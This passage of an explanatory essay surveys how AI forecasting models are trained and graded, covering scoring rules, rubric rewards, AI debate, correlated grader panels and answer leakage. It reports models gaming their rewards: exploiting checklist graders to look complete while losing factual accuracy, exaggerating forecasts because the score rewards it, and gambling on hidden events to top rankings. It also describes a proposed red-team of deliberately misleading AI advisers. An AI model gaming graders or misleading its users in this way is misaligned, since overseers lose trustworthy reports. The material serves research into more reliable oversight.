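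It is less clear that averaging fixes the reasoning. The algorithm rewards a whole attempt, including any bad argument that happened to produce a good forecast. It should penalize bad arguments more often than it rewards them, but it may need many questions to weed them out. Chandak and colleagues reduce the role of luck by asking questions whose answers are names, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. A random guess is rarely right on such a question, but it is right half the time on a yes-or-no question. Lee and colleagues also propose adding rewards for the reasoning itself. One of their proposals is to have a language model judge the reasoning, which brings back a grader that the model being trained can learn to exploit.

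### From next month's vote to a five-year treaty

Even perfect training on 90-day questions would leave the minister's treaty question outside the training data. The argument for relying on the model anyway is that forecasting practice builds general habits. A forecaster learns to start from the base rate (how often similar events have happened), judge how far each piece of evidence should move the estimate, and revise it when the facts change. These habits help with long-term questions as well as short-term ones. As early support, Chandak and colleagues report that their training also improved calibration on ordinary factual and exam questions.

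There is also some evidence from people. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) tested superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events. The superforecasters matched or beat other forecasters and undergraduates on laboratory tests of whether they treated similar cases alike, told different cases apart and obeyed the rules of probability. This suggests that good judgment is partly a single skill. But the study compared people who were already good forecasters with people who were not, so it does not show that forecasting practice produced the other abilities. Laboratory tests are also very different from tasks such as advising a minister.

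The treaty example shows how the habits might or might not carry over. If a model has learned that similar treaties collapse at a rate of 0.2 percent a week, it can calculate the chance of survival over five years, or 260 weeks, as 0.998²⁶⁰, about 59 percent. A good weekly estimate is useful for the long forecast as long as the risk stays steady. If the model wrongly puts the weekly risk at 0.1 percent, its five-year answer rises to 77 percent. By the formula above, that mistake adds only (0.002 − 0.001)², or one millionth, to its expected Brier loss on a one-week question, so training on such questions would hardly correct it. The logarithmic score is more sensitive to such errors, but a model cannot learn from it how the risk will change after an election in the rival state.

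To make forecasting useful for advice, Lee and colleagues propose breaking vague questions into forecasts. Advice on adopting a new technology would then rest on probabilities for its market success, competitors' responses and changes in regulation. The minister could similarly ask how likely the treaty is to survive if she insists on more inspections and if she does not. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an earlier essay by Alexander, applies this idea to politics. An AI system with a proven forecasting record could describe the likely results of electing each candidate, and voters would decide which results they preferred.

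A conditional forecast, which predicts what will happen if a decision is made, can be accurate and still be bad advice about whether to make that decision. For example, ministers may insist on strict inspections mainly when they already suspect cheating. Treaties with strict inspections could then collapse more often than others, even if inspections help. Alexander writes that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The institute is now studying the problem with Freeciv, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

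Forecasts can also change the events they predict. Lee and colleagues mention a recession forecast that helps cause the recession by frightening investors. The derivation for the Brier score treats p as fixed, which is safe when the events are already over, as they are in most of this training. That assumption is less safe once ministers act on the forecasts, since a minister who hears that a treaty will probably fail may start preparing to leave it.

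Alexander also has doubts about AI forecasts on long-term, society-wide and unusual questions. He asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty slowing down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. They gave estimates of 1 percent and 2.2 percent. Alexander, who supports such a treaty, decided that the question was probably outside the range these systems handle well, but admitted it was "a bad look" to reject their forecasts the first time they seriously challenged his worldview.

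## The case that better graders can fill the gap

A model can't be trained on the results of its advice if nobody will ever observe them, so some researchers want to improve the grading instead. Their grader only has to distinguish better memos about a treaty from worse ones reliably enough that a model trained on its grades improves. It doesn't have to predict whether the treaty will last.

### Checking can be easier than producing

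A sudoku may take an hour to solve but only a minute to check. According to *The Future of Facts* (2026), language models are often better at verifying answers than at producing them, which researchers call the generation–verification gap. If the gap is large enough, a weak grader can oversee a stronger adviser.

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) looked for this gap in short fiction, which has no right answers. A small model wrote several stories for each prompt, compared every pair and picked the story that won most often. A much stronger model preferred these picks to the small model's single attempts more than half the time. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for an 8-billion-parameter model than for a 4-billion-parameter one.

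They then trained the smaller model on its own judgment by having a frozen copy of the original model compare its stories. Three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the original's in 70.5 percent of comparisons, so a model can learn to write better than its grader. The smaller model's win rate against the larger model rose from 12 to 40 percent.

Fiction is a favourable case for better graders because a reader's enjoyment is close to the quality the writer wants, whereas an official can admire a memo that is wrong about a treaty. Motwani and colleagues also improved the model's score on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, by 14.6 percent. Accuracy matters in those conversations, but a language model still grades the responses.

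Only some parts of the treaty memo are easier to check than to produce. An official who could never have found an obscure inspection report can quickly confirm that the memo quotes it correctly. But deciding whether 80 percent is the right probability is about as hard as making the forecast.

### From a checklist to a training signal

A grader can therefore split the memo into parts and check the ones it can, such as whether the cited reports exist and whether the base rate comes from comparable treaties. It can also find contradictions without having an opinion about the rival. If the memo puts the risk of collapse at 10 percent a year, the chance of surviving five years is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, which contradicts the forecast of 80 percent. Lukas Finnveden, who wrote Forethought's 2024 essay, suggests that people could distrust unsupported AI claims but accept those that come with a step-by-step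 argument, once they have spot-checked some of the steps.

Rubric rewards use such checks to train a model. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the general method. For each training prompt, a strong language model uses a reference answer to write a checklist of 7 to 20 items. It labels each item as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and each label has a weight. The model in training writes 16 answers, and a grader model scores each one against the checklist. As with forecasts, the training algorithm then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely.

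One of their prompts is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with severely acidic blood over the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but correcting the acidity all at once is dangerous, so the reference answer is about 150. The checklist gives 5 points for applying the formula, 5 for recommending about 150, and 4 for explaining why only a partial correction is safe. A grader with little medical knowledge can mark these items because the reference answer supplies that knowledge.

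In the most successful version, the grader read the checklist and then gave one overall mark. Models trained this way did up to 31 percent better on HealthBench than models trained on marks given without a checklist. The same grader model marked both the training answers and this test, so some of the gain may reflect its quirks. The gain on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with known answers, was smaller, at up to 7 percent, but is harder to attribute to the grader's quirks.

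Checklists helped more when they were written with reference answers. In another comparison on HealthBench, a model trained without checklists scored 23.9 percent. Training with checklists raised the score to 32.0 percent when they were written without reference answers, and to 35.9 percent when they were written with them. Nobody has a reference answer for the treaty, so the 32.0 percent is the better guide to what a checklist could add there. Developers have already applied rubric rewards to forecasting in a system called DeepForecaster.

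### How models exploit checklists

Mahmoud and colleagues, whose weak grader gave more and more undeserved credit, also found a problem that a strong grader did not solve. They had three leading AI models compare a model's medical answers from before and after it was trained with the strong grader. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the checklists, but preferred the original model on 78.4 percent when they did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored about one point higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and almost three points lower for conciseness.

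This is probably because about 90 percent of the checklists' weight rewarded an answer for including something. Listing every way a treaty memo could mislead is much harder than listing what it should mention. Gunjal and colleagues ran into a similar difficulty when they removed the pitfall items from their checklists and the trained model's score did not change. They suspect that language models are bad at anticipating which mistakes will matter.

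*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) adds that when a model writes its own list of acceptable answers, it silently leaves some out. In *RubricArmor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to find such gaps in grading checklists before training starts. In their simplest example, a question about the capital of France, a checklist that requires only "Paris" gives full marks to an answer that places Paris in Asia. In each round, one AI agent writes a bad answer that satisfies every item, and another repairs the checklist. The repaired checklists identified the better of two answers 77.1 percent of the time, compared with 74.0 percent for the best competing method. This modest gain depends on a judge of answer quality that recognises the bad answers.

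Another defence is to keep changing the target. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a cheap grader and periodically had a stronger one, which cost about 20 times as much, mark its answers on separate benchmarks. On medical questions, the model's score from the stronger grader peaked at 31.2 percent after about 240 training steps and then declined, while its score from the cheap grader kept rising to 72 percent. On science questions, its score from the stronger grader fell 22 points from its peak.

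The team then left out a random share of each checklist's items at every step, so that no single shortcut worked every time. Leaving out 30 to 50 percent worked best. With half the items missing, the strong grader's science score averaged 57.4 percent late in training, compared with 50.4 percent for the full checklist. The medical score rose from 28.2 to 30.1 percent. Removing near-duplicate items together helped further. Leaving out items slowed the decline but hardly changed the peak scores, and the science score still fell 16 points after its peak.

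Motwani and colleagues add criteria one at a time for a similar reason. When they trained a model on a single criterion, such as plot coherence, the stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked after about 100 steps. Adding a new criterion every 100 steps kept the model improving past 1,000 steps.

### Advisers who argue with each other

A checklist can miss an error that a rival adviser has reason to point out. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose training two AI systems to argue against each other. Both answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information, and only the winner earns a reward. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

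In their example, someone asks where to go on holiday. One system suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali, which is warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to know every fact about both places, because each system has a reason to raise the fact that most weakens its opponent's case.

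Debate can also reduce a large question to a small one. Suppose a system states how many prime numbers there are up to a million, and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and the opponent says which. The first system then has to split that half the same way. After about 20 rounds the dispute is about a single number, and the judge can check whether it is prime.

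Irving and colleagues use complexity theory to describe how far debate might extend what a judge can check. A judge who can only make quick checks can verify answers to problems in the class NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy, since real debaters are not perfect and real judges make mistakes. The original scheme could also require the honest side to do an exponential amount of computing. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents versions in which the honest side needs only a polynomial amount, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially more.

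Two advisers could expose a misquoted inspection report or a badly chosen base rate in the treaty memo, but they could not settle whether the treaty will last. Irving and colleagues point out that debating whether a coin landed heads is not useful if the coin is never revealed, and the rival's future conduct is similarly hidden. The debaters may also both miss the same error, especially if they started as copies of one model.

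### Widening the bottleneck

Forethought regards ground truth as a bottleneck that people can ease if they start early. It expects AI systems to take over much of the work of building forecasting and research tools. Human judgment will then be relatively expensive, and good ways to test the tools will be scarce. Forethought therefore suggests collecting people's judgments now about what wise decisions look like, and recording researchers' internal discussions as future training data. AI labour may not speed up this collection much, because it depends on people.

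Forethought also wants researchers to look for forms of self-play (a model improving by competing with itself) that they have reason to expect will lead to the truth. Debate is an obvious candidate. But if AI systems grade other AI systems, the first grader's errors may grow rather than shrink as the process continues. Forethought admits it has no clear picture of the solution.

Another way to improve the grader is to train it on outcomes. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) collected 11,488 pairs of research ideas whose benchmark results were already known. After training on most of them, a model with 8 billion parameters picked the better idea in 77.1 percent of the test pairs, compared with 61.1 percent for the much larger GPT-5. Such a grader can rank ideas that nobody has tried, but a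 grader for arms treaties would have far fewer examples to learn from.

Finnveden proposes using forecasts of one to twelve months to help people grade longer-range ones. Researchers would instruct AI systems to reason in different ways and record which kinds of argument led to accurate forecasts. He wants findings that people can understand, such as "arguments from analogy tend to do badly", because nobody can tell whether an opaque 100,000-word prompt will still work over a longer period.

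He would also have a team make AI advisers as subtly misleading as possible on these medium-range questions. If people who take this advice make terrible forecasts, they should assume a deceptive system could also mislead them about the longer term. A simpler experiment would test whether people answer questions on a subject better or worse after discussing it with an AI system.

People will support a new method more readily while they still expect it to confirm what they believe. A government and its opposition might agree today to give weight to any forecaster with a good enough record, but they would find that much harder once a forecaster had predicted that one side's treaty would fail. Finnveden would like institutions with different political loyalties to check the methods themselves, and AI systems to begin building track records early.

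### When better than chance is not enough

One objection to all these proposals is that graders cannot penalise errors they cannot see. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) puts the limit at the judge's ability to tell good answers from bad ones. An optimist can reply that the grader only needs to be better than chance on each part of an answer, as long as someone audits it occasionally.

The arithmetic behind this reply is encouraging. Suppose a grader accepts 60 percent of true claims and 40 percent of false ones. If it compares one true claim with one false claim, and a coin toss settles ties, it favours the true one only 60 percent of the time. If it compares a memo of 20 true claims with a memo of 20 false ones, it favours the true memo about 90 percent of the time.

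That calculation assumes the grader's mistakes are independent. But if the grader mistakenly treats the rival's army as supporting the treaty, it may accept every claim that depends on that support. If its errors within each memo had a correlation of 0.39, it would favour the true memo only about two-thirds of the time, and adding more claims would hardly help.

The figure of 0.39 comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, who measured how often different AI graders make the same mistakes. The hope for panels of graders goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that if voters are independent and each is right more often than not, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be right. Kohli gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the truth. Independent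 voters with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 94 percent of the time, but the panel was right 72.0 percent of the time and its best member 71.8 percent. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

A standard formula converts the correlation r between k graders into an equivalent number of independent ones:

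Effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Nine graders with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more graders cannot raise that number above 2.6. Some of these shared mistakes may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagreed. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) also found that ten graders were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

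Having 16 graders score the minister's 1,000 memos would help much less if their errors were correlated. The winning memo's expected quality rose from 1.45 to about 2.9 with independent errors, but it rises only to about 2.0 with a correlation of 0.39. That is still an improvement, and *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a panel that outperformed each of its members even though its 21 graders were equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones. Errors in that panel had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a grader from a new family helped more than adding a new prompt for an existing grader.

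The reply fails completely if the grader is worse than chance on some kind of claim. A grader can be right about 90 percent of ordinary claims and still score a confident falsehood about the rival's intentions above an honest "nobody knows". Training then makes such falsehoods more common, and the 90 percent figure no longer applies to the claims the grader has to judge. A stronger grader may not fix this. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as their strong one, but the proportion of each type was almost the same.

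Audits can restore the incentive to be honest. Suppose a falsehood that fools the grader earns 1 point and an honest "nobody knows" earns 0.4. If auditors check one claim in a hundred, they must deduct about 60 points for each falsehood they find before honesty scores better on average. This works only for falsehoods the auditors can recognise, and it requires verified answers. Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that an AI grader no more capable than the model it evaluates cannot reduce the number of verified answers needed by more than half, whatever statistical correction is used. Auditors can check the treaty memo's sources and arithmetic today, but until the five years are up, they can judge its 80 percent forecast only by the same model's record on questions that have already resolved.

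## What models learn from questions that resolve quickly

A forecaster's record covers only resolved questions, and for AI forecasters most of those ran for days or weeks. Training on these questions improves forecasts, but it can also mislead a model about how often things happen, because questions that resolve quickly are not a representative sample of the questions people need answered.

### How developers train forecasters

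Chandak and colleagues used language models to write training questions from news articles, as did Turtel and colleagues in *Future-as-Label*. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) and *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) used training questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. The results are hard to compare because each study used different test questions.

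| Study | Training questions | Time to the answer | Reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chandak and colleagues | About 52,000 from news, plus 2,000 from the forecasting site Metaculus | At least a month after the latest news supplied | A point for a correct answer, plus a Brier-type score | Better Brier score than a model 15 times its size |
| Turtel and colleagues | 5,120 from news | Days to several weeks | Logarithmic score | Brier score on Metaculus questions fell from 0.247 to 0.179 |
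| Levy | 512 of Polymarket's busiest markets | No wait | Closeness to the current market price | A very small model came closer to market prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Afifi and colleagues | 2,113 from Polymarket | 7 to 90 days | Brier score | Brier score of 0.254, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5 |

Chandak and colleagues trained a model to name an answer and state a probability q that the answer is right. Its Brier-type reward is 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is 2pq − q², which is highest when q = p and then equals p². A guess with a 5 percent chance of being right earns, on average, only 0.0025 more than answering "Unknown" with a probability of zero. A model trained on this reward alone answered "Unknown" about 40 percent of the time, while one rewarded only for correct answers was badly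 calibrated. Adding a full point for a correct answer to the Brier-type reward raises the expected reward for the same guess to 0.0525 without changing the best probability to state, and "Unknown" answers fell to about 4 percent.

Turtel and colleagues started from a model that scored 0.247 on the Metaculus questions, about what it would have scored by answering 50 percent every time. Some of the improvement from training probably came from reducing overconfidence, since calibration error fell by half. But the trained model also beat a model from the same family seven times its size, which scored 0.211, and taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model improved its score only to 0.239.

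The result of Afifi and colleagues is less impressive than it looks. Their model and Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, both scored slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50 percent to every question. The Polymarket crowd did better, at 0.189. The trained model's lead of 0.002 over Opus 4.5 on 265 questions could also easily be luck. The questions were hard by design, with market prices between 10 and 90 percent, and the models could not see the price. When shown the price, they all converged on the crowd's forecast. Training did reduce the model's calibration error by 31 percent.

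Levy first trained his models on actual outcomes, and they ended up answering 50 percent to every question. To test whether the randomness of outcomes was the cause, he took school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75 and replaced each answer with a weighted coin toss, so that an answer of 40 became 100 with a probability of 40 percent and 0 otherwise. After 512 examples, a model trained on the tosses got about 65 percent of the original problems right. A model trained on the real answers got 75 percent, and one rewarded only for using the right format got about 67.5 percent. Models learned nothing useful from outcomes with this little data, so he switched to market prices.

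In a note added in October 2026, Levy says he regrets dividing rewards by their spread during training, which distorts proper scores, and considers his results on outcomes weaker because of it. Turtel's team left that step out, had ten times as many questions, and did get a better forecaster.

*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two training recipes on the same model, GLM-4.5-Air. Its Brier scores add up the errors on every possible answer, so they run higher than the ones above. Chandak's recipe improved the model's score on one benchmark from 0.612 to 0.583 but worsened it on the other from 0.731 to 0.765. Ye's recipe, which also trains the model to search for evidence, lowered the scores to 0.528 and 0.626, but the model still trailed the market crowd.

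Ye and colleagues tested what the model had learned by giving the articles it found before and after training to the same set of language models. The articles found after training improved those models' scores by 0.011 to 0.016. When the trained and untrained models read identical articles, the trained one did better by about 0.06, so most of what it had learned was how to turn evidence into a probability.

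### When only the surprises have resolved

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 questions, each asking whether a different treaty will collapse within five years. If every treaty has a 5 percent chance of collapsing in any given year, its chance of collapsing within five years is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6 percent. About 50 questions will resolve in the first year and about 143 within three years, all of them to yes. About 774 will resolve to no, but only when the five years are up. A model trained on the questions that resolved in the first year would learn to predict that every treaty will collapse.

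Paleka, Goel and colleagues call this logical leakage in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025). One of their examples is a question about whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, which appeared in a collection of questions that had resolved by January 2024. They found that at least 3.8 percent of that collection had resolved early, and at least 10 percent of another. An entrant in *The Autocast Competition*, a contest for AI forecasters, had pointed out that leaning towards "yes" long before a question's deadline could earn a very high score.

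The same bias makes accurate forecasters seem to underestimate how often events happen. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew every probability exactly. Until the last deadline had passed, the record showed events happening more often than the forecaster had predicted. Lehmann then looked at 2,018 resolved questions from Metaculus, only 35 of which had deadlines still to come. Including those 35 raised the observed frequency of events by 1.47 percentage points relative to the forecasts.

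A developer can fix this by keeping a question only if its original deadline has passed, whatever the answer was. Sorting questions by how long they took to resolve does not work. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) warns that the quick group would then fill with events that happened earlier than anyone had reason to expect.

The drawback of this repair is that no five-year question could enter the collection until year five. Lehmann would rather have forecasters give a probability for each period. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published probabilities of earthquakes in California over the following 30 years, which nobody can properly check until 2038. If it had given a probability for each year, seismologists could have scored the forecasts every year since. The minister could likewise ask for the treaty's chance of collapse in each of the five years and score the first forecast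 after twelve months, though that score would be little evidence of the fifth forecast's accuracy.

### When almost nothing happens in a week

Training on one-week questions avoids early resolution but biases the model toward answering no. A treaty with a 5 percent yearly chance of collapse has about a 0.1 percent chance of collapsing in any week, so roughly one in 1,000 one-week questions about such treaties resolves to yes. A model that always answers zero gets a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.001. If it also answers zero on five-year questions, it will miss all of the roughly 226 collapses expected per 1,000 treaties.

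This is a calculation, not a measured effect, and real training sets differ from it because people tend to ask about things that might happen. Afifi and colleagues excluded questions on which the market was nearly certain. That prevents a model from learning that the answer is always no, but it also gives the model no practice at estimating small risks, such as the chance that a quiet treaty will fail in a given week.

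The Brier score rewards skill at predicting rare events only slightly. Paleka and colleagues consider a test in which half the questions are coin tosses and half concern rare events with a 5 percent chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but gives 50 percent on every coin toss scores 0.125. One who gives 5 percent on every rare event but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the coin tosses scores 0.099, and ranks higher because lower scores are better.

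Mistakes in the recorded answers can exaggerate small risks. Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1 to 5 percent when an AI search tool resolves questions. Suppose the tool is wrong 2 percent of the time, whether the true answer is yes or no. Of the 1,000 one-week questions, about 21 would be recorded as "yes", and 20 of those would be false. A proper score rewards the model for matching the recorded answers, so the model would learn a weekly risk of 2.1 percent, which compounds to a 99.6 percent chance of collapse over 260 weeks. Someone can check the 21 "yes" answers by hand in an afternoon.

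Another partial fix is to have the model forecast each event from several dates, so that early forecasts count as well as late ones. Ye and colleagues compared this with training on one date per event and found that it improved the Brier score by 0.017 for forecasts made within three days of the answer and by 0.072 for those made more than 14 days ahead. This gives the model more practice at longer range, though still far short of five years.

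Paleka and colleagues also point out that a model trained on events one after another memorises them, so by the time it reaches an event in June it has already learned what happened in May. Putting the questions in date order prevents the model from learning an outcome before forecasting it, but each forecast then covers only a short time beyond what the model has already learned. They would like a way to penalise memorisation, so that the model learns to forecast without learning what happened. Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between training in date order and in random order.

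### Questions written from the news

Newspapers seldom report that a school has stayed open, so a language model that writes questions from articles will write mostly about things that happened. One published dataset asks whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. The answer is yes, but nobody would have asked that question in October. Paleka and colleagues estimate, subjectively, that over 90 percent of the dataset's questions are oddly specific in this way.

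They also measured how accurately a model could answer without forecasting. They took a small language model from 2021, gave it no news, and trained it to spot patterns in the wording of the questions. On four-choice questions from the same dataset, where random guessing gets 25 percent, it answered up to 80 percent correctly. When they rebuilt the dataset with newer models and better instructions, it still reached 55 percent. On yes-or-no questions written by people, where random guessing gets 50 percent, the same approach reached only 55 to 59 percent.

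Some developers add an altered copy of each question with the opposite answer. This balances the answers, but the questions are still strangely specific. Asking for a name instead of a yes or no, as Chandak and colleagues mostly do, removes the advantage of always saying yes, though the model still practises only on events that made the news. Late reporting also makes some questions easier than they look, because the event happened weeks before the article. When Chandak and colleagues searched for the true date of each event in their test set, only 64 percent of the questions still fell within the test period. Checking the training questions the same way would have cost too much.

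Turtel and colleagues have a better solution. They write each question using only articles from before the forecast date, so the question writer doesn't know what will happen. But they discard questions that the resolver can't settle with high confidence, which could bring back some of the bias if events that never happened get less news coverage. Automatically generated questions need not be vague. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) estimates that 3.9 percent of its generated questions would have to be annulled, compared with about 8 percent historically at Metaculus.

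### Answers that leak

When developers test or train a model on past events, they have to stop it from seeing what happened next. Restricting search results by date does not guarantee this. Paleka and colleagues searched for pages published before October 2024 and got one, dated January, that mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize awarded that October. More subtly, a search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently returned results about the city's Institute of Virology, probably because the engine's ranking reflected what people cared about after the pandemic.

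A model's training data may also include events after its official cutoff date. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 answered that it had no information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the right date. It could have guessed the date from earlier press coverage of the visit, but they recommend using only events from after a model's release, when its parameters can no longer change.

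Questions that leak their answers can also make training less effective. Chandak and colleagues told their question writer not to reveal answers, yet more than 40 percent of the questions they selected contained the answer word for word. A model trained on 30,000 unfiltered questions got worse at forecasting. It did better when trained on 10,000 fully filtered questions than on 30,000 with only the leaks removed.

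To keep answers from leaking into searches, some researchers used fixed monthly archives of news and supplied nothing from the last month before the answer. Afifi and colleagues let their model search the live web through three filters: a list of banned sites, a date check, and a language model that judged each result. Such filters also block useful evidence. In one published example, the model was forecasting whether Donald Trump would hold a diplomatic meeting with Iran. The filters rejected two pages, and evidence that negotiations were already under way appeared only in its last permitted search. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) also uses a language model as a judge, and roughly 80 percent of the forecasts removed this way showed no sign of foreknowledge.

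The usual test for leakage compares a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that this test can't distinguish leakage from legitimate knowledge. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after the models' cutoffs, so the answers couldn't have been in the training text. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, which is the same pattern leakage would produce. This is most likely because a model has more information about the world near its cutoff than about the world a year later.

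They also calculated how much a partial leak improves a score. Suppose an honest forecast is 60 percent and the event happens, for a Brier loss of 0.16. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 80 percent, the loss falls to 0.04, which is three-quarters of the improvement that knowing the answer would give. Zhang and Stadie estimate the effect of leakage by comparing the model with another whose training text ended before the test questions resolved, or by looking for a sudden jump in scores at the cutoff. With these methods they found no significant leakage in five models that would have looked suspicious under the usual test.

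The safest protection against leaked answers is to train on questions that nobody can answer yet. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* does this, but the questions its system writes resolve within three to seven days, which makes the short-horizon problem worse.

### Betting on one hidden event

In September 2024, forecasts about American student loans, tariffs and regulation in 2025 all depended on who would win the presidential election. An honest forecaster would average over both possibilities, but one who wanted to come first in a ranking would have a better chance by assuming that a particular candidate would win.

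Paleka and colleagues work through a simple version. A hidden coin toss decides whether every question in a contest has a two-thirds or a one-third chance of resolving to yes. Overall, each question therefore has a 50 percent chance. These are the expected logarithmic scores per question, where closer to zero is better:

| Forecast on every question | If the chance is two-thirds | If the chance is one-third | Average |
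|---|---|---|---|
| 67 percent | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| 33 percent | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |
| 50 percent | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The honest forecaster has the best average but almost never wins a long contest, because one of the two gamblers does better. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest said he had chosen his answers to maximise his chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each one. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether AI forecasters gamble this way.

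A proper score does not reward such bets if training covers many elections, since the losses outweigh the gains. But if all the training questions come from the year after one election, training rewards a model for assuming that result. Developers can also select for gambling by accident when they train twenty versions of a model and release the one that did best on a single year's questions. Adding more questions from the same year doesn't help. Developers can fix this by testing on several periods, with forecast dates far enough apart that each period depends on different hidden events. A model that gambles has a one in two chance of scoring very well in one period, but only a one in sixteen chance in all of four.

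### A score that rewards exaggeration

The repairs so far concern the questions. A developer can also choose a bad score, as Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, appear to have done. They trained two models to forecast how far an American share price would move over 1 to 126 trading days. If the predicted move is p and the actual move is y, a forecast in the wrong direction scores zero, and one in the right direction scores:

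2 × min(|p|, |y|) / (|p| + |y|)

Suppose a share has a 55 percent chance of rising 4 percent and a 45 percent chance of falling 4 percent. The average outcome is a rise of 0.4 percent. A forecaster who reports that average scores 0.8/4.4, or 0.18, when the share rises and zero when it falls, so her expected score is about 0.10. If she forecasts a rise of 4 percent, her expected score is 0.55. She can therefore expect to score more than five times as much by presenting a near coin toss as a large gain. Squared error would favour the honest forecast of 0.4 percent, which has an expected loss of 15.8, compared with 28.8 for the forecast of 4 percent.

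Training raised the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model's score from 24.0 to 47.0 out of 100. Guo and colleagues calculate that 84.5 percent of this gain came from the size of the predicted moves and the rest from predicting the direction correctly more often. The model's typical forecast grew from 14 percent to 79 percent of the actual move. Guo and colleagues treat small forecasts as a weakness of untrained models, but for the share in the example, the correct average forecast is one-tenth the size of the move.

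The model learned more than to exaggerate. Multiplying all the untrained model's forecasts by the best constant raised its score only to 31.6. The trained model was also better at predicting which shares would move most, and it got the direction right 72 percent of the time, up from 65 percent before training.

These figures, however, cover only tasks in which the evidence available on the day supported the move that followed. Guo and colleagues thus used the outcomes to leave out cases in which the evidence was misleading. In the last test period, 130 of 412 tasks passed this screen. On all 412, the smaller model's score fell from 46.5 to 25.9, below the 28.3 of a simple momentum rule. The larger model, with 30 billion parameters, fell from 54.2 to 35.2 but still beat every other system tested.

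A score in the high twenties requires little knowledge of individual shares. When Guo and colleagues randomly shuffled the smaller model's forecasts among screened tasks with the same horizon, the forecasts still scored 28.3. The larger model's result is better evidence of skill. Guo and colleagues also screened the training tasks by outcome, so neither model practiced with misleading evidence. Dropping that screening would fix this, and asking for a probability distribution and grading it with a proper scoring rule would remove the reward for exaggeration.

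Both trained models did better on tasks with horizons of 1 to 10 trading days than on those with horizons of 21 to 126, although nearly half the training tasks had the longer horizons. The smaller model scored 49.3 on the shorter horizons and 43.7 on the longer ones, and the larger model scored 56.4 and 52.3. GLM-5.3, a general-purpose model without this training, did better on the longer horizons, scoring 57.4 compared with 48.9 on the shorter ones. It may have had an unfair advantage because it came out in August 2026, after most of the price moves in the test had happened. It scored only 28.1 on the tasks from the final period.

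## Whether short-range accuracy shows long-range judgment

Guo and colleagues' stock forecasters looked no more than six months ahead, and the main contests between AI systems and people cover similarly short periods. AI has roughly caught up with the best human forecasters in those contests. The minister needs to know whether a system that forecasts well over weeks will also do so over five years, and almost nobody has tested that directly.

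### Level with the best people over weeks

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that gives AI systems 500 questions in each round. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from regularly updated figures such as share prices, and half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. According to the institute's *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, forecasts start to resolve after 14 days, and a system joins the main ranking after 50 days.

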